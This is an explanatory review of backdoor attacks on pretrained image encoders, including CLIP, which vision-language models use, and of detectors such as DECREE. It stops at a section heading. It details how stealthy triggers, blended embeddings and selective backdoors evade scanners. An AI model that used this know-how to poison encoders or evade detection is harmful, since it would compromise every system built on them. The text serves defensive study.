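# Detecting backdoors in pretrained encoders: the methods, why stealthy triggers get past them, and how the tests are designed

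## What is a backdoored encoder, and what can a defender see?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train encoders on large collections of images so that similar pictures get nearby embeddings, and other people then use the encoders to build photo classifiers, image search and chatbots that accept photographs. An attacker can corrupt an encoder by giving it a backdoor. The backdoored encoder behaves normally until a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it returns an embedding close to that of a target the attacker chose in advance. Defenders can try to detect the backdoor either by examining the encoder before anyone relies on it or by screening pictures as they arrive.

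*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024), a paper on one such detector, illustrates the fault with a photograph of a cat. With the trigger added, the photograph still looks like a cat to a person, though it may have a small square in one corner or a pattern too faint to notice. The backdoored encoder places its embedding among those of airplanes, so software built on the encoder identifies it as an airplane.

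### Learning without labels

Encoders of this kind come from self-supervised learning, which is training on data that nobody has labelled by hand. A widely used form is contrastive learning. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, explain it through a method named SimCLR. The training program takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each, by random cropping, blurring and the like. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair; copies of different images form negative pairs. Training then adjusts the network to shrink this quantity for every positive pair (i, j):

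$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The z's are vectors that a small extra network computes from the embeddings. Cosine similarity, written sim, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when the vectors for the two copies of one cat photograph are much closer to each other than either is to any other vector in the batch. Training uses no labels, but cat photographs still tend to end up near one another because they have much in common.

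CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies the same idea to pictures and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million captioned images from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on them, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A batch of N pairs contains N true pairings of image and caption and N² − N wrong ones. Training pulls the true pairings together and pushes the wrong ones apart. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion possible pairings.

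People use the finished encoder in two main ways. One is to train a downstream classifier by running a modest set of labelled images through the encoder and fitting a small classifier to the embeddings. The other, called zero-shot classification, needs an encoder like CLIP but no labelled images. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", embeds the captions, and assigns each new picture to the class whose caption has the closest embedding. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 classifier on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train ResNet-50.

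Training an encoder takes so much computing power that most users rely on encoders from third parties, often of uncertain provenance (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *BackdoorIDS*). The same encoders are also used in larger systems, such as LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about pictures and uses a CLIP encoder to process them.

### How the cat becomes an airplane

If f is the encoder, g the downstream classifier and x the cat photograph, the system outputs g(f(x)). The user trains g only on clean photographs, and g correctly learns that one region of the embedding space means "cat" and another means "airplane". If the trigger t moves f(x + t) into the airplane region, g will output "airplane" even though nothing is wrong with g itself. A classifier trained without any triggered pictures therefore still inherits the fault, and *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*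 (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses this point to argue for checking the encoder directly. Caption matching fails in the same way, because the embedding of the triggered cat lies closer to "a photo of an airplane" than to "a photo of a cat", and there is no trained classifier to inspect.

The backdoor takes effect only when a backdoored encoder receives an image containing the trigger. A clean encoder gives the cat image with the trigger an ordinary cat embedding, and the backdoored encoder does the same for a cat image without the trigger. So a user who tests a suspect encoder on ordinary photographs will find that it works normally.

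*BadEncoder*, the first paper to show that a backdoor in an encoder can pass to classifiers for several tasks, reports results for nearly the same example. Jia, Liu and Gong trained an encoder on one image collection, STL10, and used it to build a classifier for another, CIFAR10, which has ten classes and 10,000 test images. The target class was "airplane". With a clean encoder, the classifier labelled 12.30% of triggered test images as airplanes, close to the 10% expected by chance. With the backdoored encoder, it labelled 98.51% of them as airplanes. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 86.77% to 86.55%, a difference of 22 images in 10,000, which no user would notice.

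A clean-encoder baseline helps show how much of an attack's success is due to the backdoor. On a task of reading house numbers, the classifier on a clean encoder already assigned 46.11% of triggered images to the target, the digit one, because one is the most common digit in the data. With the backdoored encoder, the figure rose to 97.64%, which on its own would overstate the backdoor's effect.

Jia and colleagues also put backdoors into copies of two published encoders, one from Google and CLIP from OpenAI. The experiment tested what a third party could do to such encoders before passing them on, not whether the originals were flawed. In every test, at least 98.9% of triggered images were classified as the target class, and accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. A single altered encoder could also support attacks on three unrelated tasks at once, with success rates of 93% to 100%.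 If a classifier has no airplane class, the triggered cat still gets the wrong embedding, but the attacker has not chosen which label the classifier gives it.

The defences available in 2021 did badly. Neural Cleanse, which searches a classifier for a suspiciously small trigger, judged all three backdoored classifiers clean. MNTD, a detector that learns from hundreds of example models, was right about half the time on ten clean and ten backdoored classifiers, no better than chance. Both were designed for classifiers whose own training was corrupted, but these classifiers had been trained cleanly. An extension of MNTD to the encoders themselves scored 52%, though on only six encoders.

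### Poisoned data and tampered encoders

An attacker can backdoor an encoder through data poisoning or tampering. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples where a developer will collect them, but does not control the training. In tampering, the attacker controls the training or changes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. The tamperer may be a dishonest provider, or someone who downloads a good encoder, alters it and republishes it. Work on encoders usually makes this distinction, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning more broadly as any attack during the training stage, and backdoor poisoning as the kind that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a trigger.

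A defender can in principle find poisoned data by searching the training set. That search will find nothing if a third party instead altered the encoder after training, because the original training set is then clean.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) provided early evidence that poisoning the training data is enough to backdoor an encoder. They trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned images from the web. When about 300 of those images (0.01%) carried the trigger, the attack succeeded 50% of the time against caption matching. Two unrelated photographs normally had an embedding similarity of about 0.1, but adding the trigger to both raised it to 0.78. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean images.

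That poison rate was surprisingly low. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that attacks on supervised learning, where every training image has a label, usually require poisoning 1% to 10% of the data. Training sets for models like CLIP come from the open web with no human review, so an attacker could realistically insert a few hundred bad images, though not a million.

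Some later papers, including one by Hou and colleagues, mistakenly quote a much smaller number, 0.0001%, as the poison rate for a backdoor in CLIP. Carlini and Terzis reported that figure, three images in 3 million, for a different attack, which uses no trigger and makes the model misclassify a single chosen photograph. That attack worked 40% of the time.

They also found that a backdoor from poisoned data could work against caption matching yet fail against a classifier trained on the same encoder, and they could not explain why. A backdoored encoder therefore puts every system built on it at risk, but the backdoor may not work in all of them. An attack success rate applies only to the encoder in the particular use that the experimenters tested.

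### Three defenders

What a defender can do depends on what they hold, and published detectors assume quite different holdings.

The party that trains the encoder has the training data and the weights. It can search the data for poisoned examples, remove them and train again. The 2025 paper on CLIP's training samples assumes this access and reports that methods from supervised learning can fail in this setting. A developer who scraped the data from the web may have poisoned images without knowing it, and has no labels to check them against.

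A user who downloads the encoder has the weights but not the training data, and so lacks a sample of the data on which the encoder is supposed to behave normally. The user can still run any picture through the network, inspect its internal workings, compute how a small change in the pixels would shift the embedding, and retrain the network. Feng and colleagues design for a defender who has a small part of the training set or none, and note that someone with all of it could train a new encoder. Hou and colleagues let the defender substitute any public image collection, which is easy to get but may look little like the training data.

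A defender may also be the customer of a cloud service, who sends in a picture and gets an embedding back. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes encoders sold in this form. The customer cannot open or retrain the network and sees only its outputs. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows a defender in this position to run the same picture through other, publicly available encoders and check whether they agree, so the defense depends partly on those encoders being trustworthy. *BackdoorIDS* needs only the suspect encoder's outputs and the one picture in question.

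A detector that needs only outputs also works for the downloader and the developer, but one that needs more than outputs won't work for a defender who has nothing else. When a method that uses the training data outperforms one that doesn't, the difference may therefore be partly due to the extra access.

### Checking the encoder or checking the picture

Model-level detection means deciding whether an encoder contains a backdoor. The user can do this once, before deployment, without ever seeing a triggered image. If there is a backdoor, the obvious step is to discard the encoder. Feng and colleagues took this approach and tested it on 444 encoders.

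Input-level detection means deciding whether a particular picture is activating a backdoor. Hou and colleagues think of it as an alarm that runs alongside the encoder. The user can keep using a suspect encoder and reject only the pictures that set off the alarm. However, the check has to run on every picture, and it gives no warning until a picture with a trigger arrives.

Model-level studies report detection rates as a percentage of encoders, while input-level studies report them as a percentage of pictures. An input-level study often runs thousands of pictures through a single backdoored encoder, so a 90% detection rate may be weak evidence of how well the method would work on another encoder.

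### The measures

Five measures recur in this literature, and all of them can be defined using an example of ten cat photographs, five with the trigger and five clean. An input-level detector gives each photograph a suspicion score and flags those that score above 0.5.

| Photographs | Detector's scores | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five triggered | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 4 |
| Five clean | 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 |

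Two of the measures concern the downstream classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that it labels correctly. If it labels four of the five clean photographs "cat" and one "dog", its clean accuracy is 80%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it labels as the target class. If it labels all five triggered photographs "airplane", the attack success rate is 100%.

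The other three concern the detector. Its true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, here 1 of 5, or 20%. Both depend on the threshold. If the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.25, the detector catches every triggered cat but also flags two of the clean ones.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It does not depend on a threshold. There are 25 ways to pair a triggered photograph with a clean one in the table, and the triggered one scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

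Authors also report clean accuracy and attack success rate with a detector switched on. A triggered picture that the detector flags then counts as a failed attack, so in the example the success rate drops from 100% to 20%. Huang and colleagues also count every flagged clean picture as a classification error, so false alarms lower the clean accuracy they report.

Real tests are larger and less evenly split. In one of the paper's tests, on photographs of road signs, 632 pictures carried a trigger and 11,998 did not. The detector flagged 523 of the triggered pictures, a true positive rate of 82.75%. It also flagged 2,138 clean ones, a false positive rate of 17.8%, although the paper's summary of results gives 19.18% for that attack. About four in five alarms were false because there were far more clean pictures than triggered ones.

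## In what ways can a backdoor be stealthy?

Researchers use "stealthy" to mean several unrelated things. Feng and colleagues call a backdoored model stealthy if it works normally on clean inputs, as do Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*. By that definition, nearly every backdoor is stealthy, including those that detectors catch easily.

Most other uses of the word refer to one of four properties:

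- People cannot see the trigger.
- The trigger covers the whole image instead of a small patch.
- The embeddings of triggered images blend in with those of clean images.
- The backdoor is dormant: it stays inactive in the released encoder and becomes active only after someone trains the encoder further.

Each property removes a different kind of evidence that a defender could use, and an attack can have one property without the others. A claim that a detector catches "stealthy" backdoors therefore means little unless the reader knows which properties the test attacks had.

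### A backdoor with none of these properties

An ordinary patch-trigger backdoor makes a useful baseline. Feng and colleagues measured its effect with cosine similarity, the same measure that SimCLR uses in training. For two embeddings u and v, the formula is:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products. Dividing it by both vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the result is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, the result is 1.

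Feng and colleagues took 1,024 random images from CIFAR10 and averaged the similarity between them, with and without the trigger.

| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

The trigger makes the images' embeddings slightly more similar even in a clean encoder, presumably because the images all contain the same patch. In the backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity rises to 0.9904, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees between two embeddings, compared with about 76 degrees without the trigger. Images of a cat, a truck and a frog have almost the same embedding once they carry the patch.

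A defender has several clues for detecting this backdoor. The patch is visible and covers one small area, and the triggered embeddings cluster together. These clues are all present when the encoder is released.

### Triggers that people cannot see

A backdoor can be stealthy because people can't see its trigger in the picture. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes CTRL, an attack that poisons at most 1% of the training data with a repeating pattern so faint that the poisoned pictures look clean. The attack success rate was 85.3% on CIFAR10, with an encoder trained by SimCLR, but only 20.4% on ImageNet-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

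A fainter trigger is harder to notice but works less often. When Li and colleagues strengthened the pattern on the test images, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR10 rose from 36% to 99%.

Whether a trigger is visible matters little to the developer of a model like CLIP, since nobody reviews the training images anyway. It matters more when a person reviews individual images, for instance to decide whether a detector's alarm was false.

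Some attacks with invisible triggers are also much less effective when the downstream classifier is trained on clean images. Hou and colleagues tested BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP with an invisible trigger, by training downstream classifiers on its encoder. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time when 1% of the classifier's training images carried the trigger, but only 11.7% of the time when the images were clean, compared with 10.2% for an encoder with no backdoor. In the same comparison, CTRL fell from 95.4% to 63.8%, while the three attacks with patch triggers all stayed above 96%. A user who trained the classifier on trusted images would thus have blocked BadCLIP almost entirely without having to detect it. Later work showed that this weakness is specific to these two attacks and doesn't apply to invisible triggers in general.

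### Triggers spread over the whole image

A patch trigger occupies a small area that a defender can cover up, crop out or search for. A spread trigger changes pixels all over the picture, so the defender has no such area to target. Feng and colleagues limited their detector, DECREE, to patch-like triggers because it searches for a small pattern that makes embeddings bunch together. Hou and colleagues could not get a result from DECREE on CTRL or BadCLIP.

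Invisible triggers are often spread triggers, since a change that is faint everywhere is hard to see. But a spread trigger can also be visible, such as a photo filter that tints the entire picture. A patch could be faint, though none of the attacks described here uses a faint patch.

Spreading the trigger across the image can also make it harder to detect in a model's internal representations. Li and colleagues tested SCAn, a detector that looks for statistical oddities in those representations, on three backdoored models, with the detector set to wrongly flag 0.5% of clean images. It caught 97% of triggered images when the model was trained with labels and the trigger was a patch. With CTRL's spread trigger, it caught 63% when the model was trained with labels and 28% when the training was self-supervised. Changing the trigger and changing the training method therefore each lowered the detection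 rate by about 35 percentage points.

### Why training erases many faint triggers

Self-supervised learning creates an obstacle for faint triggers that other kinds of training do not. Training pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of each image, so the encoder learns to ignore the alterations, known as augmentations. These include cropping, shifting the colours and removing colour. If a trigger looks like one of them, the encoder tends to ignore the trigger too, and a cat image containing it keeps its cat embedding.

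*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presents evidence for this account. It tested three triggers from earlier work on supervised learning, including a photo filter and WaNet, which warps the picture slightly. All three worked well against classifiers trained with labels and less well against self-supervised encoders. The experimenters also inserted the backdoor differently in the two groups of models, so the gap may not be due to the training method alone.

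Zhang and colleagues also proved a result for an ideal case. Let F be the encoder, let S be the set of augmentations and let s measure similarity. The encoder is perfectly trained if, for every image x and every pair of augmentations A₁ and A₂ in S,

$$s\big(F(A_1(x)),\, F(A_2(x))\big) = 1$$

A trigger that belongs to S then cannot work. If A₁ is the act of adding the trigger, the equation requires the triggered cat to have the same embedding as every other altered copy of that cat, so it cannot have the embedding of an airplane. Real encoders only approximate this condition. Zhang and colleagues argue that in practice an encoder is insensitive to a somewhat wider range of changes than those used in training, including most slight, invisible ones.

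A model trained to tell WaNet's triggered images from ordinary augmented ones struggled, which suggests that the two overlap. *DSBA* (2026) reports a similar result for CTRL. But CTRL often works, and it reached 85.3% on CIFAR10, so resembling an augmentation is probably not enough to defeat a trigger.

Li and colleagues point to another factor, whether the trigger survives augmentation. CTRL's pattern repeats across the picture, so both cropped copies used in training still contain it. Patches can work less well, although *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) suggested that a patch is easy for an encoder to learn because its rigid appearance changes little between the two copies. When Li and colleagues poisoned CIFAR10 with such a patch at random positions, the success rate with SimCLR was 33.2%. With the patch fixed in one corner, it was 10.5%, about chance for ten classes.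 Crops often leave the corner out. BadEncoder's patch avoids this problem because the attacker alters a finished encoder directly and doesn't rely on poisoned images surviving someone else's training.

*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) reports that contrastive training pushes different images apart, which can break the link between the trigger and the target. This may be another obstacle besides augmentation.

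Ordinary training stops many faint triggers borrowed from supervised learning from working, but an attacker who knows about the problem can avoid it. Zhang and colleagues built an invisible trigger that does not resemble the augmentations. It succeeded 99.09% of the time on average across five datasets, with no triggered images in the downstream training data. The triggered pictures averaged 0.9763 against the originals on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1.

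### Embeddings that blend in

A defender who cannot see a trigger may still find it by its effect on the embeddings, unless the triggered embeddings blend in with clean ones.

Triggered embeddings can stand out by lying far from the clean ones or by being packed tightly together. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), Tao, Wang and colleagues measured both signs and found them in BadEncoder. Their own attack, DRUPE, reduces both. The table gives averages over nine combinations of datasets. The last column measures the distance between the triggered and clean embeddings relative to how widely the clean ones spread.

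| Attack | Similarity among clean images | Similarity among triggered images | Distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.33 | 0.96 | 12.27 |
| WB | 0.30 | 0.96 | 2.17 |
| DRUPE | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

WB, an attack that Tao and colleagues adapted from image classifiers, weakens one of the two signs but not the other. Its triggered embeddings moved much closer to the clean ones but stayed as tightly packed as BadEncoder's. It got past an outlier detector, but DECREE, which checks for tight packing, still detected it.

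A backdoor trigger can be invisible in the image but conspicuous in the embeddings, or the other way around. Hou and colleagues plotted embeddings using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects hundreds of dimensions onto the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. CTRL's trigger can't be seen in the image, but its triggered images form their own group in these plots, as BadEncoder's do, and Hou and colleagues judged that any clustering algorithm could separate them. DRUPE used the same visible patch trigger as BadEncoder, but its triggered images lie among the clean ones.

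The plots are better evidence about CTRL than about DRUPE. A gap in a PCA plot means the embeddings really are separated, but points that overlap in two dimensions may still be separable in the full embedding space. For DRUPE, the measurements by Tao and colleagues are more convincing because they use the full embeddings. Blending in removes only some of the evidence, however. On classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports detection accuracy of 4% for a standard detector and 60% for an improved one.

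The embeddings of CTRL's triggered images are not always separate from those of clean images, either. Li and colleagues measured what share of each triggered image's 100 nearest neighbours belonged to the target class. As they made the trigger stronger, that share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. At moderate strength the triggered images were embedded among those of the target class, but at high strength the trigger dominated the embedding and moved them away. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, a later paper by Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), includes a plot in which poisoned images also overlap with the target class under contrastive learning, though not under supervised learning. Those poisoned images were originally pictures of the target class, so some overlap is unsurprising. The separation that Hou and colleagues saw probably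 depends on the strength of the trigger and on the encoder they tested, but it still shows that hiding a trigger from people does not necessarily hide its embeddings.

### An encoder that reacts to one exact trigger

None of the four properties explains how one attack, BadVision, evades a detector. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes the attack, which targets encoders inside language models that answer questions about pictures. Its trigger is faint and covers the whole image, but the embeddings of triggered images do not blend in with those of clean images. With a backdoored CLIP encoder, triggered images had an average similarity of about 0.85 to the target image, compared with 0.29 for a clean encoder.

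DECREE should detect such bunching, but it missed the BadVision backdoor. It reports the size of the smallest pattern it can find as a fraction of the largest possible size, and treats an encoder as suspicious if that fraction is below 0.1. With the backdoor, CLIP scored 0.220 and a second encoder scored 0.498, close to the scores of clean encoders.

According to Liu and Zhang, trigger inversion, the search for such a pattern, usually succeeds because a typical backdoored encoder overreacts to many small patterns, so the search can expose the encoder without finding the real trigger. It misses BadVision's encoder because that encoder reacts only to the exact trigger and treats other patterns, even close ones, as a clean encoder would. The trigger's spread is probably not the whole reason, because in a version of the encoder without this selectivity, the search did find a faint pattern that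 made the embeddings bunch together. A defender who happened to hold several triggered images would still see their embeddings cluster around the target.

### Backdoors that are dormant at release

All the attacks above are active when the user receives the encoder, so an image containing the trigger would set them off. A dormant backdoor is inactive at that point, so even a defender who knew the trigger and tried it on the released encoder would not get the attacker's result.

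A backdoor can be inactive in the released encoder and become active when a user fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on images for a particular task. This can happen even if all the user's images are clean. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested such a backdoor on satellite photographs in 45 classes. The trigger produced the target label 0.01% of the time in the released model and 87% of the time after fine-tuning.

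The 0.01% figure shows that the trigger did not produce the target label, but it does not show that the trigger left the embeddings unchanged. The released model had not yet been fine-tuned for the 45 classes of satellite photographs, and it labelled only 2.09% of the clean photographs correctly, which is about chance. A dormant backdoor must still leave some trace in the weights, since clean training alone could not create it, and one detector designed for CLIP flagged all five backdoored CLIP models in the study.

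Whether a backdoor is dormant does not depend on what its trigger looks like. This attack uses a spread trigger, as CTRL does, but CTRL's backdoor is active from the start. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier attack, from 2019, that also stayed hidden until the user added a classifier, but its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer of the network. Their own attack survives full retraining if the attacker has guessed the user's task. With an encoder prepared for photographs of house numbers, the trigger switched 45.22% of eligible images to the target when the user fine-tuned on such photographs, but 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits.

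## Can a backdoor be found by inspecting the encoder itself?

Most methods for inspecting an encoder before use rely on trigger inversion, the search for a small pattern that acts like a trigger. If a surprisingly small pattern works, the model probably has a backdoor. The approach comes from research on ordinary classifiers and doesn't transfer directly to encoders.

### Scanners built for classifiers

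Neural Cleanse (2019) takes each of a classifier's labels and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to every image. Making a clean classifier label every photograph "airplane" takes large changes to the images, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor with "airplane" as its target.

Neural Cleanse then checks whether any label needs a much smaller pattern than the others. If $x_i$ is the size of the pattern for label i, the anomaly index is:

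$$M_i = \frac{|x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}(|x - \mathrm{median}(x)|)}$$

Suppose five labels need patterns of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20 pixels. The median size is 95, and the median distance from it is 5. The index for the 20-pixel pattern is 75/(1.4826 × 5), or about 10. Neural Cleanse treats a small pattern with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

ABS, another scanner from 2019, stimulates individual neurons inside the classifier and looks for any that push the output towards one label whatever the image shows. It then builds a trigger that excites those neurons and measures how often it works.

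An encoder has no labels for a scanner to check, but the defender can instead train a downstream classifier on the encoder and scan that. Feng and colleagues tried this with an encoder trained on CIFAR10 whose backdoor targeted a picture of the digit one. They trained three classifiers on the encoder and ran both scanners on each.

| Classifier's task | Includes the target? | Neural Cleanse (cutoff 2) | ABS (cutoff 0.88) |
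|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Animals and vehicles (STL10) | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners detected the backdoor when the classifier's task included the digit one, but missed it on the other two tasks. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to guess a suitable task and find labelled images for it.

The two misses are a little puzzling because triggered images have almost the same embedding. A traffic-sign classifier should therefore give nearly all of them the same label, which a scanner could in principle detect. The experiment used only one encoder, so it shows that the workaround can fail but not how often.

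Knowing the right task may not be enough either. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment on encoders backdoored through poisoned data. For SSL-Backdoor, the patch attack from the 2021 paper *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Neural Cleanse gave a score of 2.05 and ABS a score of 0.89 on a task that included the target class, each barely over its cutoff. Both scanners missed CTRL, whose trigger is faint and spread across the image, even on the right task, with scores of 1.52 and 0.52.

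Another option is a meta-classifier such as MNTD, a detector trained on clean and backdoored models. Feng and colleagues point out that MNTD needs 2,048 of each, and that making one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning takes 48 hours. Making all 2,048 backdoored encoders one after another would therefore take about 11 years.

### How DECREE searches without labels

In 2023, Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to scan the encoder directly. A backdoored encoder gives images containing the trigger very similar embeddings, so DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that gives different images almost the same embedding. This search doesn't require a target label.

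The search adjusts a pattern t, which holds the colours, and a mask a, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The stamped version of an image x has these pixels:

$$x'_{ij} = (1 - a_{ij})\, x_{ij} + a_{ij}\, t_{ij}$$

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel completely, and at 0.5 the two mix equally. DECREE stamps the same pattern on a batch of N images, runs them through the encoder E, and averages the similarity over all pairs:

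$$S(a, t) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{p=1}^{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(x'_p),\, E(x'_q)\big)$$

It then solves this problem:

$$\min_{a,\,t} \sum_{i,j} a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(a, t) > 0.99$$

(The original paper defines the mask the other way round, with 1 meaning that the pixel stays, yet still minimises its total. Taken literally, that would reward larger triggers. Jin and colleagues minimise the replaced area in their version, as the formula here does.)

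The search needs the similarity constraint because the smallest pattern would otherwise be no pattern at all. It must also minimise the pattern's size so that it can't simply cover every image completely with the same picture, which would make the embeddings identical in any encoder. Even a clean encoder therefore has a pattern that meets the constraint, so only the pattern's size can reveal a backdoor.

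To compare images of different dimensions, DECREE divides the mask's total by the largest total possible. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, this gives:

$$P = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}}{H \times W}$$

DECREE flags an encoder as backdoored if P is below 0.1. A CIFAR10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the cutoff corresponds to completely replacing about 102 pixels, roughly a 10 × 10 square. Replacing 204 pixels at 50% opacity would give the same P. On a 224 × 224 image, the equivalent square is about 71 pixels wide.

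The standard trigger in the small-image tests was a 10 × 10 white square, which would score 0.098, just under the cutoff. DECREE usually found a smaller pattern, because a backdoored encoder also reacts to part of its trigger. In one pair of CIFAR10 encoders, the pattern scored 0.047 for the backdoored encoder and 0.154 for the clean one. Even for a 14 × 14 trigger, which covers 19% of the image, DECREE recovered a pattern that scored only 0.049.

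### How well DECREE did in its own tests

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 with a backdoor. The backdoored ones included versions of CLIP and encoders trained on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. DECREE detected 330 of the 333 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones, an overall accuracy of 98.9%. It made no mistakes in 14 of the 18 combinations of attack, encoder and target.

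All three misses occurred in one combination, where the encoders were versions of CLIP and the target was a set of captions about the digit one instead of a single image. Accuracy for this combination was 87.5%, and DECREE caught 9 of the 12 backdoored encoders. Feng and colleagues suggest that several captions, such as "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of a one", give triggered images several nearby targets, so their embeddings cluster less tightly. A slightly higher cutoff would have caught these encoders too, but the defender would have to know that this kind of attack was likely. DECREE missed no encoders when the captions were about trucks or traffic signs.

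DECREE took 15 to 20 seconds to scan each encoder, while Neural Cleanse and ABS took roughly 2 to 10 minutes, plus more than an hour to train the classifier they scan. DECREE also does not need the encoder's own training images. It still separated clean encoders from backdoored ones when the defender used STL10 images to scan encoders trained on CIFAR10.

These results mainly show that DECREE catches strong backdoors with patch triggers. The 333 backdoored encoders are less varied than a reader might expect from such a large sample. For attacks with an image as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose attack success rate was at least 99%. The main test used the same white square as the trigger each time, although DECREE still worked in a smaller set of experiments that varied the square's colour, position, texture and size.

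Feng and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how DECREE works and trains the encoder to keep triggered embeddings apart. The smallest pattern DECREE could find then measured 0.14, so it classified the encoder as clean, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. A milder version of the evasion kept the success rate at 93.6%, but its pattern measured 0.084 and DECREE detected it. These results suggested that hiding a backdoor from DECREE would make it much less reliable, but later attacks avoided that trade-off.

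### Spread triggers and blended embeddings

DECREE assumes that the trigger is compact enough for a small pattern to imitate, and that triggered embeddings cluster tightly enough for the search to detect the cluster.

Spread triggers break the assumption about size because searches of this kind have trouble reconstructing tiny changes across the whole image. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLIP-Inspector* that these searches tend to settle on a few pixels and change them drastically. Covering more pixels does not by itself make the mask's total large. The total also reflects how strongly each pixel changes, so a mask of 0.05 across the entire image would score only 0.05. DECREE scored an encoder with CTRL's spread trigger at about 0.23, well above the cutoff below which it flags a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues put DECREE's accuracy at about 50% on attacks like CTRL and SSL-Backdoor.

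SSL-Backdoor uses a patch, so the trigger's shape cannot explain why DECREE missed it. The attack worked less than 10% of the time in Feng and colleagues' test, and a backdoor that weak may not make the embeddings of triggered images similar enough for DECREE to detect. A weak backdoor is less useful to an attacker, but the poisoned encoder is still unsafe, and the attack may succeed more often in another setting.

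The assumption that triggered images cluster together fails when their embeddings are scattered among those of clean images, as DRUPE's are. Even the real trigger would then not raise their average similarity above the required 0.99, so the search will pass over it and keep enlarging its pattern until the embeddings match in some other way.

In 2023, these gaps looked less serious than they do now, because Feng and colleagues had adapted two attacks with image-wide triggers from supervised learning and found that neither worked well on self-supervised encoders. Zhang and colleagues later built an invisible trigger that worked well on them.

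Two recent attack papers tested DECREE on encoders that violate both assumptions. *IPBA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied encoders that several parties train together, one of them malicious. The trigger is faint and spread out, and the triggered embeddings mix with the clean ones. Across six combinations of datasets, DECREE's scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.37, and Neural Cleanse's index never exceeded 1.37. The attack still succeeded 93% to nearly 100% of the time.

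*DSBA*, from March 2026, describes an attack that gives every image its own faint trigger, so DECREE has no single pattern to recover. The DECREE scores were also all above 0.1, including 0.15, 0.24 and 0.36, and Neural Cleanse again found nothing. The attack success rate was at least 93%.

Raising the cutoff enough to catch these attacks would also flag clean encoders, because the clean encoders that Feng and colleagues used to illustrate their method scored between 0.11 and 0.19. However, the attacks' developers ran these tests themselves, and the two papers share several authors. DECREE also failed an outside test in November 2026, in which Jin and colleagues found that it flagged none of five encoders with a dormant backdoor, before or after fine-tuning.

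### SSL-Cleanse: clusters in place of labels

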